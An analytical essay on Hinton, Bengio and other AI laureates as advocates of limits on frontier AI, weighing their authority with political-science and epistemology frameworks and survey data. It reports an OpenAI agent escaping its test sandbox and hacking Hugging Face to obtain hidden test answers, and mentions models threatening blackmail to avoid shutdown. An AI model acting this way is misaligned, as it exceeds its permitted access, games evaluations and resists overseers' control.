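# Senior AI scientists as advocates of limits on frontier AI, and the basis of their authority

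## Norm entrepreneurs, expert communities and the scientists in this debate

Since 2023, several of the most honoured researchers in machine learning have urged governments to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They most fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with both men, thinks this fear is misplaced.

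Few legislators or ministers can judge the technical argument themselves, so they have to decide how much weight to give the standing of the people making it. Political scientists have studied similar episodes for decades, including the campaigns against land mines and for women's suffrage, and the scientific work behind the protection of the ozone layer. Two of their concepts, the norm entrepreneur and the epistemic community, partly describe the AI scientists, and the ways in which they don't fit are also informative.

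### The scientists

The Turing Award is the yearly US$1 million prize of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society of computer scientists. Journalists often call it computing's Nobel. The association gave the 2018 award jointly to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives useful outputs. Much of the field had lost interest in neural networks by the early 2000s, but the three kept working on them, and today's leading AI models all use them. This work earned them the nickname "godfathers" of AI. CBS News applies it to all three in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), an interview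 by the news agency AFP, uses it only for Hinton.

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who worked at Google until May 2023. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for early work on neural networks. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and, according to CBS News, the most cited living scientist. He holds more public posts than any of the others. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first findings appear in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). LeCun is a professor at New York University. He spent twelve years at Meta, the later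 ones as its chief AI scientist, and left at the end of 2025 to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, owes his standing largely to the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, from which much of the field learned the subject. He has no Turing Award, but he has argued for longer than Hinton or Bengio that AI could escape human control. Andrew Yao won the 2000 Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, including the mathematics behind cryptography. He is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the only one of the seven who works in China.

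Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, and Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. They also co-wrote the standard textbook on the method. Barto has criticised companies for releasing AI to millions of people without proper safeguards, while Sutton rejects calls to keep AI under tight control.

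### From 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: Bengio and Russell sign an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and begins to speak publicly about the dangers. He and Bengio sign a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
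- July 2023: Bengio and Russell testify before a US Senate subcommittee.
- October 2023: Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell join some twenty co-authors in a paper with policy recommendations.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety, and Britain asks Bengio to lead a scientific assessment.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had backed it. LeCun had opposed it.
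- October 2024: Hinton wins his Nobel Prize.
- January 2025: Bengio and his co-authors publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- June 2025: Bengio launches LawZero.
- October 2025: Hinton and Bengio sign a call to prohibit, for now, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel publishes its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
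- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discloses a break-in. Five days later OpenAI admits that its own system did it, as Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts.
- September 2026: Employees of major AI companies resign with public warnings. On 14 September President Trump dismisses warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Two days later Canada and Germany grant LawZero CAN$300 million, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, says she will invite the largest laboratories to talks about pacing their work (RTL Today carries all four events).
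- 23 September 2026: Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies address the UN Security Council.
- 13 October 2026: More than 400 scientists, Hinton and Bengio among them, ask for an international body to record cases in which AI systems escape containment, as Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports.
- 20 November 2026: Hinton gives the interview behind Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

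Most of the warnings since the summer of 2026 rely on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block such attacks. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an AI agent (a program that carries out long chains of actions on its own) escaped a test environment meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test. The known damage was small. The agent reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. Experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought it had simply cheated at the task OpenAI set it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research,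 accepted the word for behaviour so far outside what the company intended, and pointed out that hacking another firm was plainly not an allowed way to finish the task. Neither credited the agent with malicious aims of its own. The episode is good evidence that a leading laboratory failed to contain a system it was testing, and that the system went well past what its developers wanted, but it is much weaker evidence for the worst outcomes that Hinton and Bengio describe.

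### How a norm spreads

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor, here states and AI developers. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the development of an international norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs, the people or bodies who try to persuade others to adopt a new norm, win over a first group of governments. The paper's example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found the Red Cross and campaigned for the treaty that made army medics and the wounded neutral. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm in quick succession, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the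 norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, roughly a third of those then in existence, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines had the support of 60 states by May 1997, again about a third, and by their count 124 joined the treaty that December. They base the one-third threshold on a few successful campaigns, call it a tentative hypothesis, and concede that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do.

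A third of the United Nations' 193 members would be about 65 states. For frontier AI, the number probably matters less than a second condition, the support of what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, those "without which the achievement of the substantive norm goal is compromised". Which states are critical depends on the issue. France and Britain were critical to the land-mine campaign because they made land mines. The United States and China are the obvious candidates for frontier AI. In September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

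The land-mine norm cascaded even though the United States stayed out, but it is a weaker precedent for limits on frontier AI than it looks. Each country that gives up land mines makes some people safer whatever the United States does. If the danger is an AI system that escapes control and acts across borders, one abstaining country with leading laboratories can produce it, even if a hundred states that train no frontier models sign an agreement.

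Finnemore and Sikkink say that successful norm entrepreneurs nearly always have two things, one of which is a frame, a way of naming and dramatising an issue that connects it with what people already believe. Opponents of female genital mutilation, for instance, made little progress while they called the practice "female circumcision", which invited comparison with an operation on boys that many societies accept. Hinton's frame is an AI "Chernobyl". Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), compared frontier AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, fields where the public already takes licensing for granted. These comparisons draw on the strength of older norms. A rival frame, at least as familiar, presents AI development as a race in which whoever slows down loses. Bengio rejected it directly, saying "The race is not a law of nature".

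Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms spread best across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to harm is short. The campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while the temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point. Clear and specific norms also do better than vague ones. A limit on frontier AI does poorly on both counts, because the harm lies in the future, experts dispute the steps that lead to it, and "do not build dangerous systems" is far harder to check than "do not lay mines". The Hugging Face incident helped the campaigners by giving them a dated example of one disputed step, an AI system leaving its confinement against its developers' intentions.

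The other requirement is an organisational platform. Some entrepreneurs build their own, as Dunant did, and others work through a standing body such as the UN, which offers access to governments but tends to reshape the message. Bengio has done both. He created LawZero, though it is a research organisation and only incidentally a base for campaigning. The UN panel gives him a hearing with every member state, but according to Xinhua the panel's preliminary report covers seven domains, including agriculture, child safety and cultural flourishing, so loss of control shares space with other topics.

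Finnemore and Sikkink suggest judging a norm's influence by whether those who depart from it offer excuses. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it showed that American officials recognised a norm against them. By Bengio's account, AI companies now admit that their products carry catastrophic risks but say that a race prevents them from slowing down. A company that saw nothing improper in its speed would have little reason to explain it. Another possible explanation is that the talk of danger is advertising, a suspicion that Bengio acknowledged and rejected. Trump's talk of "hoaxes" is different, because a president who denies that the danger exists has no need to excuse anything and can be answered only on the facts. Later scholars faulted Finnemore and Sikkink for paying too little attention to people who resist a new norm. Some of these scholars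 call such people antipreneurs, a term that would also fit LeCun, who likewise objects on the facts.

### Expert communities

A dispute about facts is where the second idea applies. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in international politics, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

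- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed criteria for what counts as knowledge in their field;
- a policy enterprise, a common set of practices aimed at the problem.

Such a community gains influence when leaders are uncertain. After a shock, leaders may not know their own interests, let alone which policy would serve them, so they turn to people who can explain cause and effect. The experts narrow the options, and sometimes they or their allies take posts in the agencies that carry out the policy, which makes their influence last. The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer are one of Haas's cases. Haas notes that leaders also consult experts to justify what they already meant to do, or to have somebody to blame later. One study in the same issue found that expert agreement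 prevailed only on questions well away from political conflict, and frontier AI is politically contested.

The scientists who warn about frontier AI do well on the first two of the four features. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao broadly agree that the outcome would be terrible and that training ever more capable systems, without a reliable way to control them, could bring it about. They have more difficulty with tests of validity, because nobody can measure the probability that a future system will escape control in the way atmospheric chemists could measure ozone. According to Xinhua, the UN panel itself warned that governments that wait for clear proof may miss the chance to act. A community that asks governments to move before its own tests can settle the question is asking for much more trust than the ozone scientists needed.

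The fourth feature is the weakest match. People who share the fear have at different times asked for a six-month pause, a prohibition on superintelligence, licences with compulsory insurance, and a public register of containment failures. These proposals are compatible, and a generous reader could call them one enterprise, since Haas asks for common practices, not a single bill. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement alongside Hinton and Bengio because it named a danger and prescribed nothing beyond making it a global priority. None of those executives signed the call for a prohibition two years later.

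Haas also sorts groups by whether their knowledge base is consensual or disputed. Where it is disputed, he expects to find interest groups and social movements, and LeCun's dissent alone makes it fair to call AI risk disputed. But Haas allows that a faction within a profession can be an epistemic community, and gives Keynesian economists as an example. The researchers who warn about AI could claim the same status, though they would have to admit that they speak for a school and not for computer science. Past research offers little guidance on how governments choose between rival schools of equal rank. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked at a single case.

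These scientists are not quite typical norm entrepreneurs either. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm entrepreneur as someone who wants to change what people regard as proper, with questions of truth coming second. A Turing Award is at most evidence for the truth of a claim about what AI systems may do, and has no obvious bearing on whether a state ought to license, pause or ban them. Dunant began with a standard of conduct and then sought support for it from people of high standing. Hinton and Bengio already had high standing when they began to advocate standards, and the standards they support have changed from one letter to the next.

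## What scientific standing shows, and how far it reaches

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won their Turing Award because deep neural networks had turned out to work, and the committee did not need to assess whether they were good judges of danger. The same is true of Hinton's Nobel Prize, which rewarded work he did decades before he publicly expressed concern about it. Bengio's citation record measures how much other researchers use or discuss his papers, and they can cite his methods without taking a position on whether AI could escape control.

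Hinton and Bengio know very well how networks learn, but that does not mean they can predict what a huge network will do once it has learned. Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, the procedure that traces a network's errors back through its layers and corrects the connections responsible. Bengio introduced the use of attention in machine translation. Attention lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and this work prepared the way for today's language models. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post about how far to trust the three laureates on risk, points out that they, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee the acceleration in AI that preceded their warnings.

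### Choosing between experts

The honours show that Hinton and Bengio are worth listening to, but they don't help a listener who has also heard LeCun decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem, which arises when a layperson hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own in the field to judge them by. His paper *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence she might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

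Credentials do not settle this dispute. Goldman treats them as an indirect form of agreement, because the authorities who award them certify that someone has mastered what those authorities consider fundamental. Hinton and Bengio have about the strongest credentials anyone can have, and so does LeCun, who disagrees with them.

Arguments are more promising, but a layperson can check only some of them. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge, from exoteric ones, which anybody can check. The claim that a certain kind of training tends to produce deceptive behaviour is esoteric, while the claim that an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face has been exoteric at least since OpenAI admitted it. A layperson who can't judge the premises can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert keeps producing rebuttals that the other never answers, that is some sign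 of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression without it. In the AI dispute each side answers the other, so a layperson who can't judge the answers learns little from watching.

Agreement among experts looks like the easiest thing to use, because one can count. Goldman's objection is that a second voice adds weight only if it is at least partly independent of the first. A guru's hundred devoted followers are no better evidence than the guru. He shows this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim that advanced AI could escape human control, X the fact that Hinton believes it, and Y the fact that Bengio believes it. Hinton's belief alone is worth

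P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the two beliefs together are worth

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If Bengio believed whatever Hinton believed, the numerator and denominator of the right-hand fraction would both equal 1, and his agreement would add nothing. The same would be true if he followed Hinton four times out of five regardless of the truth. His agreement adds evidence only if he would have been more likely to disagree with Hinton if Hinton were wrong than if Hinton were right.

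Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a minister initially gives H a 10% chance and thinks Hinton is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Hinton's warning should raise her estimate to about 18%. Suppose also that Bengio, given Hinton's view, had a 90% chance of agreeing if H were true and a 60% chance if it were false. His warning should then raise her estimate to 25%. If he had a 90% chance of agreeing either way, her estimate should stay at 18%, and warnings from many equally dependent colleagues should not change it.

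Hinton's and Bengio's judgments may not be fully independent. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so all three come from one small school. Goldman thinks such shared influence is common within a field. But LeCun shared that background and reached the opposite conclusion, so it evidently doesn't dictate the answer, and Bengio's agreement with Hinton probably deserves some extra weight. That doesn't mean two laureates automatically outweigh one. Goldman denies that a listener can settle a fairly even split by counting the experts on each side, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent, and AI researchers at large are also split.

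The experts do differ somewhat in their interests. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun worked at Meta and is now building his own company, whereas Hinton left Google before he spoke out. Bengio's position is less simple, because LawZero's public funding depends on governments taking the danger seriously. But he had been warning of the danger for two years before he founded LawZero, so the funding can't explain why he started. The whole discipline may also be biased. Goldman notes that researchers who compete for funds can habitually overstate their results to outsiders, and the claim that AI might end humanity also implies that AI research is extremely important.

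Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may later become checkable by anyone. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun famously backed neural networks early, when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and symbols. The forum post credits them for this, with two reservations. They chose neural networks largely because the brain has them, which is probably not why the networks succeed, and they did not foresee the later acceleration. Goldman's most convincing cases also involve questions with countless possible answers, such as how to land a craft on the moon, where a lucky guess is very unlikely. Backing one of a few rival research programmes is closer to a bet that somebody was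 bound to win. More importantly, the bet was about whether a method would work, and LeCun won it too. The same people's public forecasts about other effects of AI have sometimes been wrong.

A listener who works through Goldman's list has good reason to take Hinton and Bengio seriously but little reason to prefer them to LeCun, apart from a modest advantage on the criterion of interests. Goldman called his results mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that weighing up the testifiers may not reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement.

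### What the claim consists of

"AI may cause catastrophe" combines several claims, and a machine-learning researcher is an expert on only some of them.

Machine-learning expertise bears on what AI systems can do, although the people who build and test current models know them better than the laureates do. According to the forum post, SimCLR, from Hinton's group, was the only big paper by any of the three in the five years before the post appeared. What a system could destroy also depends partly on what it attacks. When an interviewer asked Hinton how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm, he mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation, and attacks on banking, power and water systems (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). A virologist or a grid engineer can say more than Hinton about how hard such attacks would be in their own fields.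 Hinton thought that listing the methods missed the point, which was to make sure that such a system never wants to use one.

Hinton's and Bengio's views deserve the most weight on how training shapes a system's goals. They have spent their careers on procedures that push a network towards whatever scores well, and a score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Hinton also pointed to safety tests in which models had threatened to blackmail people to avoid being turned off. But LeCun, who disagrees with them, knows the same mathematics. Psychologists and philosophers also have expertise relevant to whether words like "want" and "threaten" fit what the tests recorded. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that speculative and human-like pictures of AI prevailed. Many papers tied loss of control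 to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it applies less to Hinton and Bengio, because a system that pursues a badly chosen goal could be dangerous whether or not it is aware of anything.

How fast AI improves depends on algorithms, which the scientists understand, and on chips, electricity and investment, where engineers and economists have more expertise. Hinton's alarm began with a technical judgement about algorithms. According to a comment under the forum post, which draws on a 2023 interview, he was working on a learning method closer to the brain's when he concluded that backpropagation was going to be better. He now says that most experts expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. Their field failed to foresee the last acceleration, which is a reason to distrust their dates but hardly a reason to expect slower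 progress.

People who study accidents, regulation and international politics are better placed to judge whether companies, regulators and governments would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time. A Turing Award does not qualify someone to do so. Hinton worked at Google and Bengio has spent years among officials, which is relevant, but plenty of people without prizes have had similar experience. The laureates are far from alone in neglecting these subjects. Bareis and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed rarely considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

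Choosing a policy takes knowledge of law, economics and diplomacy, and a judgment about how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Machine-learning knowledge helps establish whether a rule can work technically, for example whether any test could show that a model is safe enough to license. A parliament needs more than that to decide whether licensing is worthwhile.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the division matters. Suppose a legislator accepts three estimates on Hinton's authority: a 90% chance that AI systems become capable of catastrophic damage, a 90% chance, if so, that training gives some of them goals nobody intended, and a 90% chance, given both, that this happens too fast for ordinary correction. The chance of all three is about 73%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that institutions then fail to contain the problem, the overall risk is about 7%. If she thinks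 there is an 80% chance, it is about 58%. The difference comes entirely from her estimate about institutions, the one step on which Hinton has no special standing.

### Outside one's own field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts "epistemic trespassers" when they pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. His leading case in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effect, and Pauling accused them of fraud.

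Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many important questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. The question of AI catastrophe risk is clearly one of these. Ballantyne argues that an expert who knows she is answering such a question from one field alone should lower her confidence unless she has a good reason not to.

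An expert speaking outside her field might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence is conclusive, or that her skills carry over. Hinton and Bengio could hardly say the first about the study of institutions, and neither claims the second. Ballantyne answers the third with psychological research, which mostly finds that skills transfer poorly when the new setting differs much from the old. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle with the same structure about warfare. In another, historians and high-school students tried to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from contradictory documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still beat the students. On regulation, Hinton is probably like the historians of other subjects, better than a random member of the public at reasoning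 about how AI might go wrong but worse than somebody who has studied how regulators fail.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, and people can acquire it through long conversation. Hinton and Bengio have contributory expertise in neural networks. Bengio may well have interactional expertise in AI policy too, since he has chaired an international assessment and advised governments. Hinton works mainly through interviews and letters, so he has had less opportunity to acquire it.

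Ballantyne describes two respectable options for trespassers. They can speak conditionally, saying what follows if another field establishes a claim, or they can work with people from the fields concerned and let them test the answer. Bengio's assessments attempt the second, which is a reason to give more weight to what he signs with a panel than to what he says alone. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers allow, provided they know when to defer and to whom. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a different objection by asking who gets to draw the boundaries between fields.

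### Whether anyone is better placed

That objection is especially strong for a new risk. When Pauling trespassed on medicine, researchers could run trials and show that he was wrong. Nobody had studied superintelligent systems when Hinton and Bengio began to warn about them, because none existed. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that there are no real experts in this domain, or none comparable to the physicists who predicted the power of the atomic bomb or the climatologists who forecast warming.

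The reply rebuts the charge of trespassing but also lowers the value of the testimony, because if no one has the relevant expertise, Hinton doesn't have it either. The forum post accepts this and recommends giving the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but giving any individual less weight than one would on an ordinary scientific question. A friend of its author had dismissed the danger but changed his mind after Hinton spoke out in May 2023, and the author thinks the friend moved too far. The reply is much stronger on the goals of future AI systems, where there may be no experts, than on safety regulation and how states come to cooperate, where there certainly are.

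Hinton claims less for himself than some of his admirers claim for him. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio in Australia that people were estimating the risk by instinct, without evidence. Wood reports that he put the honest range well above 1% and well below 99%, and said that nobody knows what figure to give.

This is to his credit, but it makes him awkward to quote as an authority on the odds, because his Nobel Prize adds no weight to a figure he calls a guess. His case for caution doesn't need a precise figure, though. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing, and if the risk is anywhere in his range, it would be foolish, as he told the ABC, to build such systems before somebody knows how to control them. But the argument depends on the lower bound. "Well above 1%" is as much a product of instinct as the rest of the range, and someone who shares LeCun's view will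 reject it.

### Public trust in AI scientists

The public views AI scientists less favourably than other scientists. The best evidence comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which compares US adults' attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It uses a panel survey run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered the climate questions. The questions about AI scientists and scientists in general had 1,555 respondents in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. Respondents rated a group on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, self-correction and benefit. Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

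| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |

Americans rate AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists, but the gap in trustworthiness is more than twice as large. Prizes and citations are evidence of competence, which most people don't doubt. Ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had used AI by 2025.

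A more direct question gave a similar result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) reported that 46% of respondents trusted AI scientists at least a moderate amount, compared with 72% for scientists in general. Trust in scientists in general has barely changed since. The center found it at 70% in a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, compared with 30% for business leaders, but that survey did not ask about AI scientists.

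Liberals and conservatives differed less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of other scientists. On the combined scale, Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the difference was only 0.28 points in 2025. At that time, a scientist who warned about AI could expect people in both parties to listen, unlike a climate scientist. The figures predate President Trump's dismissal of the warnings as "hoaxes", so the gap may no longer be so small.

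Low trust in "AI scientists" is hard to interpret for Hinton and Bengio, because respondents may have pictured the people who build AI and not the people who warn about it. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and respondents who rated them poorly on that item may agree with Hinton. A later survey suggests that this worry is widespread. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, and 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

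Eom and colleagues also sorted people by how far they accept science as a source of knowledge and guidance for society. Among those who accept it most, 48.4% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, slightly fewer than the 52.9% among those who accept it least. Support for AI research differed much more, at 74.9% in the first group and 50.2% in the second. The Americans most inclined to defer to scientists are thus the most likely to support the research that Hinton and Bengio want governments to restrain. Many of those who share the two scientists' fear of AI have little regard for scientific authority.

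## Warnings against the speaker's own interest

Americans doubt the trustworthiness of AI scientists more than their competence, and another prize would do little to change that. A scientist who gives something up in order to speak might do more, because listeners then have less reason to suspect the motive. A warning is against interest when the speaker loses money, position or reputation by giving it, and the AI debate has several possible examples. Hinton left Google, Bengio publicly opposed the direction of the research that had made his name, and in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, quit two months before any of his equity would have vested.

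### Why a cost matters

Take again the claim H, that advanced AI could escape human control, and a listener who gives it a 10% chance. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe nobody in particular. Suppose the warning comes from a man who sells protection against rogue AI. Fear is good for his business, so he would probably warn either way, with a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the listener a new estimate of

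(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 13%.

Now suppose the warning comes from an employee of an AI company, whose shares will lose value if people believe her. She might well keep quiet about a real danger, so her probability of warning is only 0.4 if H is true. But she would hardly ever raise a false alarm, so it is 0.05 if H is false. The new estimate is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

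The employee's warning is much stronger evidence of danger than the salesman's, even though she is only half as likely as he is to speak up about a real one. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker is to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. That ratio is 8 for her (0.4 / 0.05) and about 1.3 for him (0.8 / 0.6).

The 47% figure applies only if the listener had this particular employee in mind beforehand and waited to see what she would do. But the public hears from whoever decides to speak. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each of them, acting independently, has a 0.5% chance of quitting with a public warning even if there is nothing to fear. The chance that at least one will do so is above 99%, so one resignation from a large workforce is weak evidence on its own. The share of the staff who resign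 would be more informative if anyone knew what share to expect from a company whose product was safe. This problem is much smaller for Hinton and Bengio, because only three people shared the 2018 Turing Award and two of them have issued warnings.

### Experiments on unexpected speakers

In the best-known experiment on this effect, by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in 1966, people read an argument about the powers of the courts and the police that supposedly came from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was not very persuasive when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which was in his interest, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger law enforcement. *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, uses the result to illustrate that people trust those who seem to have nothing to gain.

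Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked more closely at why this happens in an experiment published in 1978. Wendy Wood describes the experiment in her 1978 master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the case so that readers began with no strong view. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech supporting the environmental side. Participants might learn that he had past ties to industry or to environmental interests, or that his audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

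A lawyer with an environmental past may have a *knowledge bias*, meaning that he honestly reports a slanted view of the facts. A candidate addressing environmentalists may have a *reporting bias*, meaning that he tells his listeners what they want to hear, whatever he thinks himself. In both cases the speech was less persuasive when it matched the suspected bias than when it went against it. Participants thought the candidate who pleased his audience was insincere, but they thought the environmental lawyer was sincere and still doubted that he was right.

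The candidate who told company workers what they didn't want to hear risked losing their votes. The lawyer with an industrial past risked nothing, and gained credibility just by saying something people wouldn't expect from someone with his background. So the experiment is about broken expectations, and a speaker's self-interest is one of several things that create those expectations.

The effect is common but not universal. Wendy Wood listed nine studies from 1942 to 1976 in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest or impartial and were more persuasive. She also cited studies in which the effect failed to appear. In one, by Koeske and Crano, speakers who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but were just as persuasive as a speaker listeners knew nothing about. Few of the researchers had checked what listeners expected, which may explain some of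 the failures.

She suggested a further limit that matters for talk of human extinction. The effect depends on the listener reasoning that only the facts could have led such a person to make the claim. A listener who finds the claim outlandish may look for another explanation, such as that the speaker is a crank.

In a later experiment, reported in *When research is me-search* (2021), participants judged a researcher, Dr. Lohr, who either did or did not have a personal stake in the topic of veganism. On average, the stake made no significant difference to how far they trusted him. People who liked veganism trusted him more if he was personally affected, and people who disliked it trusted him less. The effect was small, adding about 4% to the variation in trust that the researchers could explain. Still, it suggests that audiences may interpret a scientist's personal involvement differently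 depending on what they already think. Someone who already fears AI may take Hinton's regrets as proof of honesty, while someone who doesn't may see him as an old man too attached to a story about himself.

### What a cost can show

All of these experiments measured whether people believed a speaker, not whether the speaker was right. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's *bias*, the average gap a listener should expect between its reports and the truth, from its *expertise*, how closely its reports track what later turns out to be true. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased but still useful to anyone who knows the error, whereas a scale that shows random numbers is useless even if they average out to the correct weight.

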